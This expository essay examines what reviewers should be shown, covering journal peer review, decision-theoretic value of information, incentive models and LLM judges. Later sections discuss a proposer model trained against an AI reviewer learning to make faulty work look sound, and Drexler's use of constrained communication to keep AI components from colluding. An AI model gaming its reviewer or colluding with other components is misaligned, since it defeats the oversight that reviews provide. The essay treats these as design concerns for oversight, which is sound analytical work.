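# What to Show a Reviewer: Blinding Against Bias and Context for Judgment, in Human and AI Review

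## What a reviewer can be shown and why some of it is hidden

In a review, someone other than the maker judges a piece of work, usually before anyone else relies on it. Journals review papers, funders review grant applications, programmers review one another's code, and developers now have language models review what other language models have written. Whoever arranges a review also decides, on purpose or by default, whether the reviewer sees who made the work, how the maker argued for it, what instructions the maker had, and what earlier reviewers thought. Blinding means withholding some of this information from a reviewer who could have had it. People do it to keep bias out of the verdict, but they risk withholding something the reviewer needed.

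Suppose an editor removes the authors' names from a biology paper before sending it to a reviewer. The reviewer cannot check whether the same group has already published the result elsewhere, or whether other laboratories tried and failed to repeat the group's last three findings. Both checks are easy if the names are restored, but then the reviewer also knows that the senior author has a Nobel Prize or works at a little-known college, and it is hard to read the methods section without being influenced by that.

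People who want reviewers to see authors' names think that hiding them withholds evidence. Largent and Snodgrass (2016) collect their arguments in *Blind Peer Review by Academic Journals*. An author's earlier papers and citations help the reviewer know what to expect. A known institution gives the reviewer reason to presume that the authors did the work they describe. A reviewer who knows the laboratory need not ask whether its staff can carry out a difficult technique. The scientists interviewed for *Overflow in science and its implications for trust* wanted to judge each paper objectively, but they also used reputation as a stand-in for trustworthiness. These aims conflict, and removing the names resolves the conflict by giving up the use of reputation.

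In 2019, the toxicology society SETAC began hiding authors' identities from reviewers to reduce bias and promote equity. Schlekat (2025), in *Double-Anonymous Peer Review and Open Science*, summarizes the case against this policy made by Christopher Mebane, an editor at SETAC's journals. Mebane argues that funding sometimes influences findings, and that hiding the sponsor from reviewers makes this bias harder to spot without removing it. Only editors see the names, funding and disclosures, which asks a lot of them. Reviewers also lose evidence, because the policy hides the data availability statement and its links to the stored data.

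The other camp wants acceptance to depend only on whether the manuscript is correct and insightful and advances the field. They consider an author's name an unreliable guide to quality and think reviewers can recognize a good paper without it. Largent and Snodgrass retell a story from the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who wrote 15 to 20 papers at the University of North Dakota that he could not get published. After a few years at Harvard, he had placed most of them in mainstream journals. Rosenthal acknowledged other possible explanations but suspected that his new affiliation had something to do with it. Field experiments have since tested that suspicion.

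In *No Peeking*, a philosophical defence of blinding, Ballantyne and Celniker (2024) add that good intentions offer little protection against bias. Friendship makes reviewers more lenient, rivalry makes them harsher, and those who have seen the name cannot be relied on to set it aside, so they would rather remove the name than ask for self-control. In answer to practical objections, they point out that software can compare a manuscript with a database of published work before review, and that an editor can check for conflicts of interest between the blind verdict and final acceptance. The software addresses much of the worry about prior publication, though it may miss an old result in new words. It does little about the laboratory with the failed replications, because comparing text doesn't show whether a group's results hold up.

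### Single-blind, double-blind and triple-blind review

In single-blind review, the reviewer knows who the author is, but the author does not know who the reviewer is. Double-blind review hides each from the other. Open review hides neither, and a journal that uses it may print the reviewers' names and reports with the paper.

Triple-blind review hides the author's identity from the editor as well. The philosophy journal *Ergo* uses this system. Its editors ask any reviewer who recognizes the author to decline without saying why, because the explanation could reveal the author to the editor. By contrast, Ballantyne and Celniker describe *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, one of the most prominent American science journals, as single-blind.

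NISO, an American standards body for publishing and libraries, replaces "blind" with "anonymized" in its *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023), out of concern that the older word is ableist. It also defines triple anonymized review more strictly than usual, requiring that the editor not know who the reviewers are either. Ballantyne and Celniker keep "blinding" because a journal can hide both the authors' identities and a study's results from reviewers, and results have no identity to anonymize. AI review needs that wider sense of the word, since most of what a developer might withhold from a model is not a name.

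### The inputs

Six sorts of input can reach a reviewer. Journals and AI systems have them in different forms.

| Input | In journal review | When an AI model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The work | The manuscript | A plan, code change, design or answer |
| Governing material: whatever the work had to respect | The data, the cited literature, the journal's requirements | The user's instructions, source documents, decisions already agreed |
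| The author's identity and record | Names, affiliations, funding, past papers | Which model or person made the work, and how often its work has failed |
| The drafting conversation | Messages between co-authors, which reviewers almost never see | The exchange between user and model that produced the work |
| The reasoning | Laboratory notes, working drafts | The step-by-step text a model writes before its answer |
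| Earlier verdicts | Other reviewers' reports, or reports from a previous journal | Scores from other judges, or a review of an earlier version |

Arguments over journal review have mostly been about identity, but the NISO vocabulary also covers other information a reviewer might see. It has a separate entry for whether reviewers may read one another's reports before making a recommendation, so a journal could hide every name and still show each reviewer what another thought. It also encourages journals to tell authors whether they accept reviews already commissioned by another journal.

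AI review differs most from journal review in that the reviewer can see the drafting conversation and the reasoning behind the draft. No journal editor sends a referee the co-authors' emails. But when a model does the drafting, the whole conversation already exists as text, often with the model's reasoning, and passing it to the reviewer takes a line of code.

### Relevant to which question?

Ballantyne and Celniker offer a test for what to withhold. Information is task-relevant if it is good evidence for accurately answering the question the reviewer is given. Otherwise it is task-irrelevant. Evidence is good, in their sense, if it makes someone more justified in accepting an answer. They apply the test to authorial information (name, affiliation, gender, race, age, socioeconomic status and professional record) and to facts about the data, which include the data themselves, how the researchers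 collected them and how they interpret them. One reason to hide data from a reviewer is that a finding can set off prejudice as easily as a name can, for instance when it has political implications or threatens a theory the reviewer holds.

What a reviewer should see depends on the question they are asked. In a trial of a new way of teaching reading, for example, the pupils' scores might go up. If the reviewer is asked whether the trial's design could measure the effect of the teaching, the rise in scores doesn't help, because a badly designed trial can produce a rise too. Seeing the scores may even do harm, since a reviewer who dislikes the teaching method then has a motive to find fault with the design. Some journals therefore judge the methods before they let anyone see the results. But a reviewer who is asked whether the conclusion follows from the data needs to see the scores.

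The review of the biology paper can be divided in the same way. Ballantyne and Celniker separate vigilance tasks, in which a reviewer judges whether a paper's methods and arguments are properly aimed at the truth, from interestingness tasks, in which a reviewer judges how novel the paper is and what it will contribute to its field. The fact that the authors published the same result two years ago settles whether it is new but has no bearing on whether it is correct.

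Information that is relevant to judging a paper can still bias a reviewer. Ballantyne and Celniker imagine an old-school reviewer who is annoyed by new statistical methods and marks down every paper that uses them. Blinding can't prevent this, because nobody can assess a paper's statistics without seeing them. What counts as relevant also varies by field. In another invented case, an ethnomusicologist studies music in Tibetan villages, and colleagues might reasonably want to know whether the researcher is an outsider, since that could affect what the researcher managed to record. Ballantyne and Celniker leave such decisions to each field.

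The objection to hiding information from reviewers is hardest to answer for an author's track record. If 95% of an author's past papers are good, and a reviewer is less reliable than that at telling good papers from bad, trusting the record leads to fewer mistakes than trusting the reviewer. As an illustration, say the reviewer is right 80% of the time on good and bad papers alike. Of 1,000 papers by this author, 950 are good and 50 are bad. The reviewer would reject 190 of the good ones and accept 10 of the bad ones, making 200 mistakes, while accepting all 1,000 unread would result in 50.

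Ballantyne and Celniker reply that in practice nobody is in a position to do this. An editor may have a record without knowing whether it is a good guide. The new paper will differ from the old ones in topic, technique or team. Researchers may work hard until they have tenure and then lower their standards. And a public record consists of published papers, so it leaves out the failures that would correct it. They conclude that track record is best treated as task-irrelevant, whatever its value in theory. That seems right for most journals, but it depends on the available records being poor. By their own test, a record good enough to trust would be task-relevant.

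### When the reviewer is a language model

An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to evaluate a piece of text. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which a powerful model receives a prompt with judging instructions and another model's output to judge. Developers use LLM judges because human evaluation is expensive and hard to scale, as the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The term is also used more loosely for models that annotate text no model wrote, for example to build a dataset. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) distinguishes these annotators from models that evaluate other models' outputs. Only the evaluators count as reviewers for the purposes of blinding.

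The prompt given to an AI judge can be very short. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a sample that tells the model it is an expert evaluator, gives it a question and a response, and asks for a step-by-step analysis followed by a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A pairwise version shows two responses and asks which is better. A third format adds a reference answer for factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

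The single-response prompt has no place for the author's identity, the drafting conversation or earlier scores, so a developer who copies it sets up a blind review, perhaps without noticing. It may also hide instructions that the reply was supposed to follow. If a user asked early in a conversation for summaries of under 200 words, and the judge receives only the user's last message and the reply, it has no grounds for marking down a 400-word summary.

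An editor has limited control over what a human referee knows, since the referee may have heard the talk, read the preprint or recognized the prose. A language model retains what it learned in training, which can include a well-known author's style. Beyond that, it has only the text the developer supplies and whatever it can retrieve if the developer has also provided a search tool. This control over the input makes it easy for the developer to blind the model or to show it everything.

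The choice of what to show a reviewer matters most in systems where one model routinely proposes and another evaluates. Eric Drexler has proposed organizing advanced AI this way, in what he calls the open agency model. Some models generate many different proposals, critics help select among them, and other agents carry out the chosen plan in bounded steps, instead of a single agent making its own plans and acting on them. In Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, humans make the choice, while AI systems point out problems and clarify trade-offs. Drexler stresses that the proposal describes roles, not the systems that fill them, so the same language model could write a plan in one call and criticize it in the next. The proposer and critic would then differ mostly in the text each receives, so showing the critic everything the proposer read and wrote would remove much of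 the separation between them.

Drexler's remarks support both withholding information from a critic and sharing it. The later essay lists constrained communication among the things that keep the parts of such a system from colluding, which is a reason unrelated to prestige for withholding information. But Drexler also considers poorly explained plans good candidates for rejection, and a critic can apply that rule only if it sees the explanation.

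The value of a track record as evidence also changes when the author is a model. Ballantyne and Celniker point out that a researcher's new paper is never identical to the last one, whereas a machine's widgets are. A trained model with fixed weights is much closer to the widget machine. Its effort doesn't decline as a researcher's might after tenure, and its developer can log every failure as well as every success. Its tasks still vary, and a good record on summaries may be weak evidence of how well it writes database code. But a developer could have a complete record of the same author doing the same kind of work, which Ballantyne and Celniker think no editor has.

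## How a true fact can make a verdict worse

A developer's complete record of a model's past work is good evidence about the model's next piece of work, and decision theory seems to support showing that record to the reviewer. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a coherent agent never expects to do worse by making a free observation before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the proof and its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

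The proof is short. Let P(H) be the agent's probability for each hypothesis H, and u(a, H) the payoff from act a if H is true. An agent who chooses without looking picks the single best act and expects

max over a of Σ_H P(H) u(a, H).

An agent who first observes a result E, and then picks the best act for that result, expects

Σ_E max over a of Σ_H P(H) P(E|H) u(a, H).

The chances of the different results add up to 1, so the first expression equals the second with the "max" moved outside the sum over E. In the second, the agent picks an act for each result separately. It could pick the same act every time, and then it would do as well as the agent who didn't look. So looking can't lower the expected payoff, and raises it unless one act is best whatever the result.

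In a review, the acts are accepting and rejecting, the hypotheses are that the work is sound or faulty, and the author's name is another observation. The guarantee holds only on average, so a name can still mislead an ideal reviewer about a particular paper.

David Blackwell, another statistician, compared whole sources of information, which he called experiments. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he counts one experiment as more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any pattern of expected losses achievable with the second is also achievable with the first. This holds whenever someone with the first experiment's result could imitate the second by discarding detail or adding noise unrelated to the truth. Blackwell also proved the converse for choices between two hypotheses, such as sound and faulty. Anyone can turn a full file into a blind one by deleting the name,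 so an ideal reviewer does at least as well with the full file, however serious each kind of error is. (The data-processing inequality in information theory expresses a similar idea.) But Blackwell's comparison leaves many pairs unranked. For example, a file with the name but no data may be better than a file with the data but no name for some decisions, and worse for others.

### A worked example

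Suppose a reviewer must judge 1,000 proposals, 500 from group A, where 80% are sound, and 500 from group B, where 50% are. The reviewer reads each proposal, and 90% of sound proposals and 20% of faulty ones pass this reading, whichever group they come from. Accepting a sound proposal gains 1 point, accepting a faulty one loses 5.67 points, and rejecting a proposal scores 0. If p is the chance that a proposal is sound, accepting it gains p − 5.67(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 5.67/6.67, or 85%.

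After the reading, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the work is sound, and it is easiest to apply with odds. Sound work passes 4.5 times as often as faulty work (90% against 20%), so a pass multiplies the odds that the work is sound by 4.5. Sound work fails one-eighth as often as faulty work (10% against 80%), so a fail divides those odds by 8.

| What the reviewer believes before reading | Odds of soundness | After a pass | After a fail |
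|---|---|---|---|
| Group unknown, 65% sound | 13 to 7 | 89.3% | 18.8% |
| Group A, 80% sound | 4 to 1 | 94.7% | 33.3% |
| Group B, 50% sound | 1 to 1 | 81.8% | 11.1% |
| Group A, wrongly believed 98% sound | 49 to 1 | 99.5% | 86.0% |

To a blind reviewer, any pass has an 89.3% chance of being sound, so the reviewer accepts every pass. A reviewer who knows the group and weighs it correctly accepts passes from A but rejects passes from B, which are 81.8% likely to be sound, just below the threshold for acceptance. A reviewer who thinks 98% of A's work is sound accepts everything from A, because even A's failures seem 86% likely to be sound.

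| Reviewer | Sound accepted | Faulty accepted | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 585 | 70 | +188 |
| Knows the group, weighs it correctly | 360 | 20 | +247 |
| Knows the group, believes A is 98% sound | 400 | 100 | −167 |

The third reviewer has correctly learned that A is the better group, yet does worse than someone who rejects everything unread. The size of the mistake matters less than whether it changes a decision. If the reviewer had believed that A was 97% sound, they would have given A's failures about an 80% chance of being sound and rejected them, and the value would have stayed at +247. One more percentage point of overconfidence lowers the value by 414.

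Even correct use of the group harms some proposers. The gain of 59 over blind review comes from turning down all of B's passes, 225 sound proposals along with 50 faulty ones. The payoffs in the example leave out this harm, so an organisation that cares how it treats B's proposers would have to count it separately.

If the two mistakes are instead equally serious, so that accepting faulty work scores −1, the reviewer accepts anything with more than a 50% chance of being sound. In both groups, passes are above 50% and failures are below it. The blind reviewer and the correctly informed one therefore make identical decisions, and each scores 585 − 70 = +515. Knowing the group can no longer improve a correct decision, so revealing it can only do harm. Even a small mistake about the group is enough. A reviewer who believes A is 90% sound gives A's failures a 53% chance of being sound, accepts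 them too, and scores +475.

In this example, knowing the group is useful only when the acceptance bar lies between 81.8% and 94.7%, where A's and B's passes fall on opposite sides of it, or between 11.1% and 33.3%, where their failures do. At any other bar, the reading alone determines the decision. Someone deciding whether to reveal a fact can therefore ask whether any correct decision would depend on it before asking how strongly it correlates with quality.

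### The assumptions reviewers break

The third reviewer's result is consistent with Good's theorem, which measures expected value by the agent's own probabilities. A reviewer who believes A is 98% sound expects +433 from knowing the group and +371 from reviewing blind, and so would sincerely say that knowing the group helps. The actual results are −167 when the group is known and +188 when it is not. Real reviewers can make this kind of error. The field study *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* concluded that reviewers' preferences based on authors' characteristics did not rest on well-calibrated beliefs.

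A reviewer who starts with accurate beliefs can also respond too strongly or too weakly to new evidence. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, explains why overreaction is the more dangerous mistake. In Whitmeyer's example, an action pays 20 in a good state and loses 30 in a bad one, while doing nothing pays zero, so the action is worth taking only if the good state is more than 60% likely. The agent starts at 50% and receives a signal that should raise this to about 56%. An agent who overreacts goes to 62.5%, acts, and loses about 1.9 on average. With higher stakes, such losses can be arbitrarily large. An agent who underreacts can miss opportunities but never does worse on average than with no information.

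That reassurance compares having some information with having none. A reviewer who has read the work already has some, so it does not show that learning the author's name is harmless to a reviewer who gives it too little weight. Whitmeyer shows that an underreacting agent can do worse with more information than with less. Suppose an agent starts at 50% and moves only half as far as the evidence warrants. With a coarse signal that should take the belief to either 0% or 75%, the agent reaches 62.5% on good news, which is still enough to act, and earns 5 on average. A finer signal splits the good news into two kinds, which should take the belief to 62.5% and 87.5%. The agent reaches only 56% on the weaker kind, does not act, and earns about 4.6 on average. In the same way, an extra fact about the author can split favourable readings into strong and moderate cases, and a cautious reviewer may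 no longer act on the moderate ones.

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers agents who hold a range of probabilities and judge each option by its worst case within the range. Free information can't hurt these agents if they can fall back on a policy that ignores it, but it can if they must act on it. People often defend disclosure by assuming that reviewers have this fallback and can ignore whatever doesn't help. Ballantyne and Celniker doubt that reviewers can set a name aside. An instruction to disregard the name restores the fallback only if reviewers can follow it.

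*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists further conditions for Good's theorem. The information must be free, but reading a long file uses up a reviewer's limited attention. The agent's acts must also leave the probabilities of the possible states unchanged. The paper also cites the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who showed in 1971 that acquiring information can reduce welfare because of how others respond to it. In the worked example, 80% of A's proposals are sound however the reviewer behaves, but in practice that share may change if proposers know how the reviewer decides.

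### Threshold and discrimination

A reviewer's threshold is how much evidence of soundness it demands before accepting work. Its discrimination is how well it tells sound work from faulty work. Raising the threshold and improving discrimination are easy to confuse because both can make the reviewer reject more faulty work, but a higher threshold also makes it reject more sound work, which better discrimination can avoid.

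Suppose the reviewer in the example scores each proposal and passes any that score above a certain mark. At the original mark, it rejects 80% of faulty proposals and 10% of sound ones. Someone then tells the reviewer that the author is careless, and it raises the mark. It now rejects 94% of faulty proposals, but also 28% of sound ones. An experimenter who tested it only on faulty proposals would miss the extra rejections of sound work and conclude that the warning had made it a better reviewer.

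A standard method for separating the two changes assumes that impressions of sound and faulty work form two bell curves of equal width, and measures the distance between their centres in standard deviations. This distance, called d′ ("d-prime"), is about 2.1 both before and after the warning, so the reviewer has become stricter but no better at telling sound work from faulty work.

Strictness may still be worth having. If faulty acceptances are weighted 5.67, the new mark raises the value of blind review of the 1,000 proposals from +188 to about +349. With equal weights, it lowers the value from +515 to +447. But the developer could get the same strictness by moving the mark directly, without telling the reviewer anything about the author, and has a reason to do so if the label raises the value only by correcting a badly placed mark.

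The group label in the worked example helps sort the whole pool, because A's proposals are better on average than B's. It doesn't help sort the proposals within A, since they all carry the same label. Similarly, if a single model writes everything an AI reviewer sees, naming that model can't in itself distinguish its good drafts from its bad ones, though it may shift the reviewer's threshold. Naming the model could improve discrimination if it changed what the reviewer looked for, for example by prompting a check of the citations when the model is known to invent them. Measuring a label's effect on identical work doesn't show whether the label improved discrimination or only shifted the threshold, because a changed verdict may come from the threshold alone.

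### When proposers respond to the review

In *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation* (2011), the economists Taylor and Yildirim study how the choice between blind and informed review affects how hard people work. In their model, an evaluator can see a proposer's ability under informed review but not under blind review. The proposer decides how much effort to put in, and more effort makes the project more likely to be good. The evaluator then sees an imperfect signal of the project's quality and accepts or rejects it. She chooses in advance whether the review will be blind, but she can't commit to an acceptance standard.

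That inability causes the trouble with informed review. Once the project is finished, the effort is in the past, so the evaluator makes her best guess about quality. She expects good work from an able proposer and accepts it on weak evidence, but demands strong evidence from a less able one. Proposers can anticipate this, and it gives them less reason to work hard, because the able ones will probably be accepted anyway and the less able ones probably won't be. The resulting standard is too lenient on able proposers and too harsh on less able ones, compared with a standard that balances selection against incentives.

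An evaluator who could commit to standards in advance would choose different ones. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun (2021) report in *Testing under Information Manipulation* that in Taylor and Yildirim's version with commitment, the best standards are harsh for proposers who find effort easy and soft for those who find it hard. Droege (2019) points out in *First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts* that keeping to such standards would sometimes mean rejecting work the evaluator knows is good. Blind review gets part of the benefit without commitment. It holds everyone to the same standard, which often gives better incentives, but the evaluator can no longer use a proposer's ability as evidence about the project.

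Taylor and Yildirim find that the evaluator prefers blind review when most proposers are able, when acceptance is worth a lot to them, or when the quality signal is precise. The opposite conditions each favor informed review. Droege explains two of these conditions. Selecting good projects is crucial when the pool of proposers is weak, but matters less than getting proposers to put in effort when the pool is strong. Knowing the proposer's ability also adds little when the signal is precise.

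The worked example can show a crude version of the incentive effect. With the original costs, the correctly informed reviewer rejects everything from B, so a proposer in B gains nothing by doing sound work. Under blind review, sound work raises the proposer's chance of acceptance from 20% to 90%. Suppose this incentive raises the share of B's proposals that are sound from 50% to 60%. The blind reviewer then accepts 270 sound and 40 faulty proposals from B, and the total value rises to about +290, above the +247 of informed review. An informed reviewer who knew of the improvement would accept B's passes too, since 87% of them would now be sound. But as long as the reviewer expects only 50% of B's proposals to be sound, it rejects them all, and B's proposers have no incentive to improve.

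Taylor and Yildirim's model leaves out prejudice, which Droege adds in an audition where the evaluator can see both ability and gender and marks women down by a fixed amount. If the bias is strong enough, even this evaluator does better with a blind audition, because able applicants then work hard and less able ones stay away. This result holds when effort reliably produces a good performance, but if performances are uncertain enough, the highly biased evaluator may not do better with a blind audition.

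It is less clear how much this matters in academic publishing. *Double blind vs. open review* (2020) simulates authors and reviewers who adapt their behaviour over time, and finds that neither system consistently leads authors to put in more effort. Over many submissions, a careless author may sometimes get lucky with reviewers, and the effort saved can outweigh the lower acceptance rate. The simulation compares double-blind review with open review, so it doesn't directly test Taylor and Yildirim's model, but it is a reason to doubt that changing what reviewers see will reliably make authors work harder.

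### When the proposer is a model trained against the reviewer

Developers can use a reviewer's verdicts to train the model that writes the proposals. The reviewer scores many of the model's drafts, and training makes drafts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Taylor and Yildirim's concern about incentives partly applies here. If the reviewer accepts everything from a trusted model or rejects everything from a distrusted one, good and bad drafts get the same score and the model has nothing to learn from. A smaller bias may do no damage, because some training methods score each draft relative to others for the same task, so a label that adds the same amount to every score cancels out.

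The selection part of the argument applies with or without training. A reviewer who doesn't know which model wrote the work loses whatever the model's identity would have revealed about the work's quality. The loss is smaller if the reviewer can judge the work precisely by reading it.

Much of the rest depends on the proposer being a person. A researcher weighs the effort against the chance of acceptance and may give up. A training process doesn't give up in this way, and it changes the model's ability, which Taylor and Yildirim hold fixed. After training, a model adjusts to the reviewer's standards only if its prompt contains information about them. The developer can also fix the acceptance rule in advance, which Taylor and Yildirim's evaluator can't do. If the AI reviewer reports a score and ordinary software applies the cut-off, the developer can reveal the author while keeping the same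 cut-off for every author, though the score itself may still change with the name.

Training also adds a problem that their model leaves out. In their model, effort makes the work better, but an AI model trained against a reviewer may learn to make faulty work look sound. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun study this second kind of effort, using a job candidate who can improve a test result without becoming any fitter for the job. When gaming by unfit candidates is the main concern, the best standard to commit to tends to be harsher than usual if most candidates are probably unfit, and softer if most are probably fit. A softer standard can help in the latter case because unfit candidates put less effort into gaming it. When the main effect is that fit candidates work to show their quality, the best adjustment more often goes the other way. A developer would need to know which kind of effort the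 training produces before copying either policy.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) concludes more generally that the more heavily a decision depends on data that interested parties can manipulate, the more they manipulate it and the less informative it becomes. The decision-maker should therefore commit to giving the data less weight than it seems to deserve. The model isn't about AI, but the reasoning suggests limiting how far a reviewer's score can depend on anything the proposer can polish without improving the work, such as a confident explanation. The limit would be hard to keep, because once the data is in, the best response is to put more weight on it, as Frankel and Kartik note in *Improving Information*, their slides on the same model. A developer who relaxed the limit for that reason and kept training the proposer would bring the manipulation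 back.

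## The material without which errors cannot be seen

A reviewer can often judge a proposal well without knowing who wrote it. But some errors are mismatches between the work and something outside it, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the outside material cannot notice them. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes such a case. Someone asked an AI system what people typically pay to build another storey onto a house. The system looked up three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. An LLM judge that read only this reply, which was fluent and declined to guess, looked for errors three times and found none. When the same judge also received the passages, it objected that the first one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

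If the passages had been silent about cost, the very same reply would have been correct. A judge that reads only the reply has identical input in both situations, so it must treat them alike, and whichever verdict it gives is wrong in one of them. Information theory expresses this limit as the data-processing inequality. Let F be whether the work is faulty, Y the work itself, and V a verdict that the reviewer reaches from the work alone. Then

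I(F; V) ≤ I(F; Y),

where I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In plain words, thinking about the work can lose information about the fault but can't create it. A more skilful reviewer gets closer to the limit on the right, and only more input can raise that limit.

Training may give a language model judge extra information, such as roughly what a house extension costs, and the judge might infer that passages on the subject would mention a price. But it can't determine from training what these three passages contained. A later check also can't recover what an earlier step discarded. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI agents from their logs, warns that if a pipeline deletes suppressed evidence instead of marking it, detecting the violation is "not hard, but impossible".

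The first step in designing a review is therefore to list the kinds of error it should catch and, for each kind, what the reviewer must compare the work with to see it.

| Error the review should catch | What the reviewer must compare the work with |
|---|---|
| An answer contradicts its source | The passages or article behind the answer |
| A reply breaks an instruction | Every instruction in force, including any that the user gave only in conversation |
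| An answer relies on a rule that has since changed | The later rule, and the dates of both |
| An assistant sends a file to the wrong person | Who the recipient is, and who may read the file |
| A code change breaks something elsewhere | The code that depends on it |
| An idea is not new | Earlier work on the subject |
| An argument contradicts itself | Nothing beyond the work |

The file-sharing error comes from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026). A user asks an assistant to share everything in the onboarding folder with a colleague. One of the three files, titled "Team Reference Sheet", is a headcount plan that only HR and managers may read, but nothing in the request or the title shows this. Wu and Gong tested 120 such requests, half of them harmless. A checker that examined only the content made the right decision in 68.8% of cases, while a checker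 with a database of people, files and access rules was right in 93.0%. The added facts may not explain the whole difference, because the two checkers also work differently. The test also supplied a complete database, so the result is a best case.

### A better judge or a better-informed one

Kumar and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of what a judge is shown. They used seven public datasets, covering tasks such as question answering, summarisation, translation and arithmetic, in which human labels or a program could show whether an output was faulty. The same model, given the same prompt, judged each item with and without the material the output had to be consistent with. On two of the datasets, they repeated this with three judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini.

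One of these two datasets contains claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Judges were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims they flag and the share of supported claims they leave alone, so guessing earns 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The other dataset was RAGTruth, the collection of AI answers with human-marked errors that includes the house extension example. It was scored with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged errors that are real. Opus, the strongest judge, scored 0.217 without the source, below the 0.336 that the mid-tier Gemini model scored with it. Three models cover a narrow range, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, and one with much wider knowledge might do better without the source, but it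 still wouldn't know what was in a company's private files.

Judges without the source also flagged many correct sentences as faulty. On a set of news summaries, Gemini without the article flagged 93% of the faulty sentences and 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the faulty sentences and 31% of the correct ones. The article made Gemini less likely to flag sentences of either kind, but better at telling them apart. On these figures d′, the measure introduced in the previous section, rises from about 0.6 to about 1.5.

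The benefit depended on the kind of error, as the table above would suggest. Before scoring, Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 categories of error by how much of the evidence lay outside the output. Showing the judge the source raised the share of errors found by 21 percentage points on average when all the evidence lay outside the output, but lowered it by 10 points when all of it lay inside. The losses came partly from translations out of English, where the judge did 7 to 11 points worse when it saw the English original. Without those translations, the correlation between the benefit and the amount of outside evidence is weaker. A reviewer whose only job is to catch clumsy phrasing may do better without the source.

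All three authors work for Hosho, a company in this field. They recorded their predictions and pass marks in advance, in a private repository that outsiders can't yet check. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met their pass mark and 50 got the direction right. Most attempts to derive precise quantities from theory failed, but the broad contrast between judges with and without the source held up. The strongest evidence for that contrast comes from labels that other researchers had published.

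### Substitutes for the source

Many developers already have a reference answer, a correct answer to the same task that someone prepared earlier. It is shorter than the source and easier to compare with the work, so it is tempting to give the judge the reference answer instead of the source, or to give it both.

Each news article came with a good summary by a human writer. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge this reference summary alongside the article, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618, and the share of correct sentences it wrongly flagged rose from 31% to 70%. The article alone had raised precision, the share of flagged sentences that contained errors, from 0.544 to 0.739. Adding the reference lowered it to 0.579, which cancelled 82% of the gain. With the reference alone, the judge did no better than with neither text. This is probably because two good summaries of one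 article pick different facts, and a judge that relies on the reference treats any fact missing from it as unsupported.

This problem disappears when a question has only one correct answer. On such questions, the judge scored 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with the source material and 0.645 with neither. Other questions fall in between, with reference answers that are right but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) tested 624 answers and found that judging by references wrongly passed 5 and wrongly failed 66. So an answer that matches the reference is probably right, but one that doesn't match needs checking against something else.

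References have also helped on open-ended tasks, when the judge chose the better of two responses. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models as judges in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. With a reference from a stronger model and detailed instructions for using it, the judges agreed with human choices 79.1% of the time, against 73.7% without a reference. Earlier prompts that added a reference with little guidance reached only 74.0% to 74.8%. The pairwise format may explain why these results differ from those for the news summaries. A gap in the reference can count against both responses in a pair, whereas a judge that checks a single summary sentence by sentence objects wherever the reference has a gap.

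*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) measured how closely three AI judges agreed when they graded Thai bar-exam essays. Agreement was 0.77 with all the materials, 0.57 without the grading regulation and 0.47 without the model answer. However, judges given the same model answer can agree and still be wrong, because they all rely on an answer that may omit something.

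Judges may also disregard a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy in grading by the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. This habit would cause errors when the reference reflects a law or company policy that changed after the model was trained, even though ignoring a false reference seems sensible.

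A plausible but unrelated document also does harm. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the true source with another item's source of the same length, the judge raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the true one. The judge also found more of the real errors with the wrong source than with none, apparently because it flagged more of everything.

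### How much of the source, and in what form

The judge could find most errors with only a small part of the source. In one experiment on RAGTruth, Kumar and colleagues gave it only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. It found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, which was enough to miss the pass mark set in advance. Excerpts chosen this way are also poorly suited to finding omissions, because a fact the answer leaves out may not be close to any of its claims.

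The amount of material mattered less than its relevance. Adding up to ten irrelevant documents to the true source lowered recall by 2 to 5 points. Asking the judge to restate the source before judging lowered accuracy on long documents from 0.700 to 0.665. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint was more useful, reducing false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 but lowering recall by half a point.

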